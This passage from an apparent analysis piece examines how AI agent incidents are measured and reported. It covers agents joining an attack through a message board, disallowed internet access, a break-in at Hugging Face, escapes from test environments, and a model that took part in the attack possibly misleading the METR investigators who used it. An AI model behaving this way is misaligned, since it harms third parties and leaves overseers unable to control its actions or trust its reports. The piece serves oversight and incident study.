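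The figures for OpenAI have a similar problem. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, no more than about 6% ever used the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it gave METR's team by searching for contact with the board, so the team couldn't compare the agents that used it with others that were equally stuck but gave up or kept working on the assigned task.

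Companies also miss incidents. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the company still did not prevent the July attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which happened in January. A company that searches hard and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither. We can't rank the companies by their number of reported incidents, or conclude that a company without a report has had none.

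OpenAI chose the dates that the independent investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The investigators did not examine the questions that matter most for forecasts of takeover: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

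There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analyzing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also acknowledges that it considered how a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, but it stands by its conclusions.

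Companies could partly fix this by publishing, for each model, how many test runs included both an impossible task and a way out of the test environment, and what the model did in each. Those records would include runs in which a model found the way out but didn't use it, which rarely appear in incident reports.
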